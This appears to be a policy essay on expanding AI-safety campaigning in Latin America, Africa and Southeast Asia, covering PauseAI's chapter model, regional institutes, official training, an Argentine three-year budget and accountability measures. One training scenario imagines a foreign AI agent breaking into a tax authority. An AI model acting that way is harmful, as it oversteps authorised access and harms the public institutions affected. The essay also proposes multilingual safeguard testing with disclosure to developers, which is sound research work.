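PauseAI tries to overcome the shortage of organisers by having existing ones train new ones. Chapter leaders teach volunteers to run events and approach politicians, then help the best of them start new groups. In Germany, a full-time volunteer plans the first event with people in a new city, travels there and helps them hand out flyers. The new group then joins a monthly call, and the national chapter keeps it going if its leader leaves.

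PauseAI's chapters form a federation. Each adopts the same mission statement, public positions and code of conduct, and may add to them but not contradict them. The chapters use the PauseAI name under a licence that the global organisation can withdraw. According to its guide for national groups, PauseAI offers them small grants, coaching and marketing material, and leaves national lobbying and press work to them.

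The method has worked in parts of Europe. PauseAI's French chapter started ten local groups between December 2025 and June 2026, according to the organization's June fundraising appeal. There is much less evidence that the method works outside Europe. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, is more than 80% confident that ten times the money would produce a large, effective movement in under two years, but nobody has tried this in a country where PauseAI had no existing contacts.

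PauseAI says some chapters ended because one or two of their main volunteers moved away or got busy. A salary makes that less likely. The funding appeal from BAISH, the Buenos Aires group, works out at about $3,000 a month for a senior post. Paying only one leader would still be risky, because that person could leave with the press contacts and the mailing list password.

### An institution to employ them

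Public-facing AI safety work needs an institution that can sign contracts, keep accounts and stay open when a grant ends. The most detailed plan for one in Latin America is the AI Safety and Opportunities Institute, which the think tank ITS-Rio designed for Brazil with support from CEBRI, another think tank. Government, business and academia would share control so that none of them could take it over, and the institute's experts would adapt tests from other countries before inventing new ones.

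The proposed Brazilian institute's designers consulted more than 40 foreign researchers in Paris in February 2025, then more than 25 Brazilians, two-thirds of them from government organisations. How to fund the institute was left undecided. Participants suggested public, private or mixed funding, perhaps through an existing body such as Inmetro, Brazil's measurement and standards institute. CEBRI's paper includes no budget for the institute but, based on 2024 figures, lists about $7.5 million a year for Singapore's and more than $65 million for Britain's.

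If Brazil built the institute, it would still be poorly suited to campaigners. Consultation participants wanted it to supply knowledge rather than advocacy because they feared that taking sides would weaken its technical work. Their examples of "red lines" were existing bans on uses such as mass surveillance. A host like Inmetro would also bring its own priorities, since its *Artificial Intelligence Center* describes its work as driven by industry demand. Still, a Brazilian campaign could cite the institute's tests, and specialists could build careers there without moving to London.

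Southeast Asia's governments are further along. On 26 October 2025, the leaders of ASEAN, the region's association of states, declared that they would set up an AI Safety Network (ASEAN, 2025). Their digital ministers endorsed the declaration in January 2026, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). The network is voluntary, and CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* reports that leaders left ministers to find long-term funding for it.

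It is unclear whether the ASEAN AI Safety Network's secretariat in Kuala Lumpur has opened. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) reported that it was expected to open early this year under a council of senior officials. *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO* reports that Malaysia has also announced a national AI safety institute, which will test models and train specialists. Campaigners in the region could lobby these bodies but are unlikely to get funding from them.

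In Africa, existing institutions could host this work. Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, reports that AI4D, which it funds with a Canadian agency, has set up 12 AI laboratories at public universities in 11 countries, along with three policy hubs. The Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa has its own board and several funders. Adding two posts to an organisation like this would probably be quicker and cheaper than founding a new one. The host's other work could absorb the two people within a year, so a donor would need a written agreement setting out their duties.

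### Materials that start from local words

PauseAI's guide suggests that a new national group copy the organisation's website, translate it and adjust it "to taste". This is easy, and AI translation has made it easier. But a translated page keeps the original's assumptions about what readers know. In Portuguese, *segurança* means both safety and security, so a Brazilian who sees a leaflet on *segurança da IA* may expect advice about passwords.

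A public leaflet on AI safety may need to start by explaining what AI is. Qhala Trust, a Kenyan organisation, ran AI masterclasses for policymakers in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Many participants at first couldn't distinguish AI from ordinary automation or from putting records online, according to Qhala's researcher Mucha in *Implementing AI Literacy Programs for Policymakers*. They also lost interest when speakers used technical terms. If senior officials have this trouble, a leaflet that opens with misaligned superintelligence will probably lose most other readers.

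Someone writing new material for a region could start with an idea that people there already debate. The Brazilian researcher who mapped AI safety work in Latin America suggests dependency, the old regional complaint that foreign companies and governments make the important decisions. The worry that humans will gradually lose influence to AI is similar, but on a larger scale. A Brazilian reader may find it easier to go from "we don't control this technology" to "perhaps nobody does" than to start with rogue machines.

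This work mostly takes a writer's time. When it fails, it is usually because the people who read it could have read the English version anyway. Neither PauseAI's two African chapters nor Vietnam's antoan.ai has published evidence about who reads its work. A simple check is to give a draft to 20 people outside the field and ask each to explain it back. In Kenya, where about half of adults in 2025 had heard nothing about AI, it may be better to test a radio script before a website.

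### Evidence from the country itself

Local evidence gives journalists a reason to cover AI safety and makes it harder for ministers to dismiss it as foreign science fiction. Singapore's government already produces some. Its AI safety institute checks whether safeguards work in languages other than English, as The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust* reports. In October 2026 the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited the institute as a model and urged every country to build a minimum of safety infrastructure.

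Latin America has large gaps in safety testing that students could help fill. As of June 2026, nobody had built a Spanish-language safety test on the scale of Brazil's MiJaBench, and no test covered attempts to break safeguards in an indigenous language. Four scholars paid at the rates of AISAR, the Argentine scholarship programme, would cost $14,400 plus computing. They could test whether current models refuse requests for help with weapons or hacking as reliably in Spanish, Quechua and Guaraní as in English.

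Some of this work may not produce campaign material. If the safeguards turn out to be sound, the group should publish that too. If the scholars find a serious weakness, they should tell the developer before the public. The company may then fix it before the press reports it, which would make people safer even though the campaign would lose an example.

### Training for officials, journalists and judges

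Qhala's masterclasses have the best format so far for teaching officials. The class is free and lasts six hours, according to Qubit Hub's *AI 101 Masterclass for Policymakers*. In each country, 30 to 60 people attended from ministries, regulators, legislatures and other public bodies. Mucha found that debates, case studies and policy simulations worked much better than lectures.

In Lagos, for instance, participants designed AI traffic control for the state transport ministry. The class in Pretoria in March 2026 looked for uses of AI that would quickly save the government money, and sorted them by risk. They rated checking the population register for visa fraud as high risk, and a chatbot in several languages as low to moderate. Abiero, Qhala's policy lead, reports these details in *Ethical AI Governance for African Policymakers* and lists the main dangers as biased systems, foreign exploitation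 of African data and labour, misinformation, strain on water and energy, and lost jobs. The list omits loss of control and weapons. The closest the paper comes to those topics is a lesson from Lagos that people remain responsible for using AI safely however intelligent it becomes.

A safety organisation could keep the format and add a case about AI. Participants might play a cabinet that learns a foreign AI agent has broken into the tax authority and has to decide whom to call. The case could be based closely on the incidents of 2026.

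Qhala has held the classes, but it is hard to tell whether they changed anything. Mucha relies on participants' feedback and facilitators' impressions, with no test before and after and no record of what officials later did. The brief puts the cost of such workshops at "low–moderate" without giving a sum. The Star's *Q academy to train public servants in AI as it launches* (2025) describes a plan for Qhala and Apolitical, a company that trains public servants, to give 500 African policymakers access to online courses. Its results are still to come. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that 55 policymakers and institutional leaders from 22 countries have graduated from a four-month fellowship run by another organisation. Four months is a big commitment for an official, but six hours of training may have little lasting effect.

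Qhala's list of participants includes neither judges nor journalists. Judges matter because a court can stop a government from using a system, as one in Buenos Aires did with facial recognition. Journalists would be cheaper to reach. The Bogotá hackathon cost $104 per person, and at that rate a weekend for 30 reporters would cost about $3,100.

Companies already train people in AI on a scale that no safety group can match. Google's charitable arm funds an ASEAN Foundation programme that has supported more than 3,000 trainers and reached more than five million people, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *ASEAN unveils digital outlook, AI readiness research* (2026). The programme covers ethics as well as skills, but most Southeast Asians who receive AI training will probably learn how to use AI long before they hear an argument for limiting it.

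### Allies who have their own members

Digital-rights groups know the officials and the courts, and unions can bring large numbers of members to events. PauseAI has tested alliances with groups like these through a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", which uses worry about work to start conversations about catastrophe. In France, the campaign brought in six partner organisations, collected more than 70 personal testimonies, and prompted an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers. *Le Monde* covered a survey by PauseAI's French chapter.

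An alliance costs little money, but it can damage trust. A call-centre worker in Manila who joins a campaign about layoffs and then receives leaflets about extinction may feel tricked. PauseAI says that people who joined its London march over present-day harms came round to the idea of a pause on their own in a discussion afterwards. That is the organisers' account of people who had already chosen to march, so it is weak evidence of how members of a union branch would respond.

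Agreeing on a demand that both sides want for their own reasons would be more honest, and probably more durable. A data workers' association and a safety group could both ask companies to report serious incidents and to protect employees who speak out. The safety group should also expect to support its partner's issues. Digital-rights coalitions from the Global South have told the UN that "AI safety" gets too much attention, and a newcomer who only asks for signatures will confirm their suspicions.

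A shared name can also damage a group that has done nothing wrong. Readers of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, PauseAI's June appeal, argued that the public will judge PauseAI by the behaviour of PauseAI US, however clearly the two separate their management. By the same reasoning, a chapter in Jakarta would be judged for disputes in California that it had no part in.

### A three-year budget for Argentina

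Argentina is a reasonable case for estimating the cost of this work. BAISH already has a community to recruit from, 39% of adults told Pew they were mainly concerned about AI, and campaigning is about as free as in the United States. Organisations there have also priced local work, though some items in the budget below are based on assumptions instead.

| Item | Basis of the price | Three-year cost |
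|---|---|---|
| Two senior staff | $3,000 a month each, from BAISH's appeal | $216,000 |
| Two junior organisers | $1,200 a month each, twice AISAR's half-time pay | $86,000 |
| Employer's contributions | Assumed 25% of pay | $76,000 |
| Five part-time volunteers in other cities | €175 a month each, PauseAI's rate | $36,000 |
| Office | Assumed $1,000 a month | $36,000 |
| Four training weekends a year for 30 people | $104 a person, Bogotá's cost | $37,000 |
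| Four research scholars a year | $600 a month for six months, AISAR's rate | $43,000 |
| Two foreign trips a year | $3,000 each, PauseAI Australia's estimate | $18,000 |
| Local materials and a question in four opinion polls | Assumed | $60,000 |
| Accounts and legal advice | Assumed $10,000 a year | $30,000 |
| Reserve | 10% of the above | $64,000 |
| Total | | $702,000 |

The total is about $234,000 a year, and roughly three-fifths of it is based on prices that organisations have paid, offered or asked for. Doubling the assumed rent would add less than 6%, while a 50% rise in senior pay would add nearly $150,000. A bare version with one senior and one junior employee in a borrowed office would cost about $63,000 a year in pay, but it would lose half its staff whenever somebody resigned. A volunteer may donate the office, as happened with PauseAI Kenya.

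This one office would cost more than PauseAI, a campaign group, spent worldwide from 2023 to June 2026. But the sum would be ordinary for Open Philanthropy, the field's main donor, which gave more than that, about $954,000, in two grants to Condor Camp in Brazil.

PauseAI's June appeal sets out three levels of yearly funding. At $300,000, PauseAI would survive with its executive team and two training conferences, and the Argentine office alone would use 78% of the money. At about $1 million, it would hire a policy director, a fundraiser, an operations director and two regional organisers, and concentrate on new chapters in Asia. At about $3.5 million, it would have five regional organisers, a content team, paid advertising and senior lobbyists in places such as Britain and the EU. Money for chapters would grow roughly tenfold.

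None of these funding levels would pay for a set of national offices. The whole $1 million would let PauseAI run four offices like the Argentine one, and offices in Tokyo or Seoul would cost more than one in Buenos Aires. In practice, the money would pay for regional staff who help chapters get started. National chapters would still have to raise their own funds, so a grant to PauseAI's headquarters may not pay for a lasting campaign in Indonesia or Argentina.

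### Whose agenda?

If a foundation in San Francisco paid the whole $702,000, an Argentine critic could fairly ask why a group with foreign money, a foreign name and a demand written in Europe should speak for Argentines. The funding would determine which risks the staff worked on, and some of the country's best graduates would spend their time on a danger that few of their neighbours had raised. The critic could also object that donors who made their money from AI companies had profited from the AI race and were now paying people in a poorer country to ask for it to stop.

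The criticism already makes Latin American institutions wary of hosting safety programmes and some governments wary of calls to slow down.

The criticism of foreign funding applies to nearly everyone in the debate. Foreign donors also pay for much of the digital-rights work in poorer countries, and the Global Center on AI Governance lists the Gates Foundation, the Atlantic Council and Meta among its research funders. Microsoft paid for part of the Brazilian institute proposal, which Brazilians wrote. Refusing all outside money would leave only groups that volunteers can run in their spare time. It makes more sense to ask whether the funders or the local groups have the final say.

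A local board helps if it can hire and dismiss the head of the group, turn down a grant, and leave an international federation without the group having to close. PauseAI's licence would make leaving difficult, because a chapter that left would lose its name and perhaps its website and social media accounts. A group could protect itself by registering under its own name and joining as a partner. The tobacco-treaty alliance, which was funded with Western money but let its members debate how to spend it, offers some evidence that this kind of control works, though nobody has tested it in AI safety.

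Local donors would be better proof of support than a board. PauseAI's French chapter has shown that people will pay to belong. If 500 Argentines gave $4 a month, they would cover about a tenth of the budget, and the group could point to them when a senator asked whom it represented. No AI safety group in Latin America or Africa is known to have raised money from its own public on this scale. The rest would still have to come from foundations. Spreading it among several foreign donors would help protect the group if one collapsed as FTX did, though foundations whose staff all know each other are not fully independent.

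Letting local people choose the demands answers the objection most directly, but the evidence for it is mixed. Michael Bloomberg's tobacco programme set most of its goals from New York, and many poorer countries still passed the laws it promoted. But a campaign about a danger that nobody has seen has less evidence to persuade people with, so it probably needs local consent more.

### One demand for everyone?

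PauseAI's leaders argue that a movement needs a single clear demand, and theirs is the treaty. They call the pause a means to an end and say they would support something better if it appeared. With a common demand, politicians in one country can see that people in others want the same thing, which weakens the argument that a rival will never agree.

Campaigning for a treaty gives an organiser in Nairobi little to win. Kenya can't pause a laboratory in California, and supporters who march repeatedly for something their government can't deliver will probably stop coming. A group that worked only on local priorities such as credit scoring might do a lot of good, but it would have become a digital-rights organisation and could no longer tell its donors that it was working on loss of control.

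A workable compromise is for local members in each country to also choose one national demand that their government could grant within about three years. They would need to show that it lowers the risk of catastrophe. A rule that developers must report serious incidents to a national regulator would qualify, as would a requirement to test a model's safeguards in the national language before the government buys it. A right to appeal against a credit score would not qualify, though the group could still support an ally who campaigned for it.

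The international demand could also come from the region. In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, The Straits Times reports. A framework convention normally begins with general duties and adds stricter rules later, so it falls well short of a pause. But campaigners in Manila or Jakarta could ask their governments to back Singapore's proposal and then press for a pause as one of the stricter rules. PauseAI's charter would let a chapter do this as long as it kept supporting the pause.

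### Measures that outsiders can check

Groups often report how many people joined a chat, attended a workshop or visited a web page, because these figures are easy to collect and nearly always rise. A donor or a sceptical Argentine journalist also needs measures on which a group could fail. The targets below are guesses at what the Argentine budget should be able to achieve.

| Subject | What anyone could inspect | Target after three years |
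|---|---|---|
| Survival | Published accounts and staff list | All four posts filled, at least one by a former trainee |
| Local support | Share of income from Argentine donors | 10%, from at least 500 people |
| Training | Dates and places of events that trainees organised themselves | 12 a year |
| Politicians | Names on a public statement about loss of control | 30 of the 329 members of Congress |
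| Public attention | The same poll question in Argentina and Uruguay, in years one and three | A rise at least five points larger in Argentina |
| Policy | Laws, purchasing rules and votes at the UN | One official commitment on severe AI risk |

The poll should ask people to name the dangers of AI without offering a list, because a list would suggest answers. Uruguay is included for comparison, since opinion may change everywhere after the next big incident and a rise in Argentina alone would prove little. If each poll questions 1,000 people and about one in ten mentions losing control of AI, a gap between the two countries of less than four points could easily be chance. Even a larger gap might come from an Argentine scandal unrelated to the group's work.

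The policy target is the most important, but meeting it is the hardest to credit to anyone. The group could keep a dated record of whom it met and what it asked for, then compare the wording of its requests with any policy the government adopts. An evaluator with no ties to the donor should read both the record and the policy.

The donor and the board should also agree beforehand when to stop. If after 18 months the group had no local donors, no signatures from Congress and no trainee running an event, they could move the remaining $350,000 or so to an organisation that had already earned some trust, such as a university laboratory or a digital-rights group willing to add catastrophic risk to its work.
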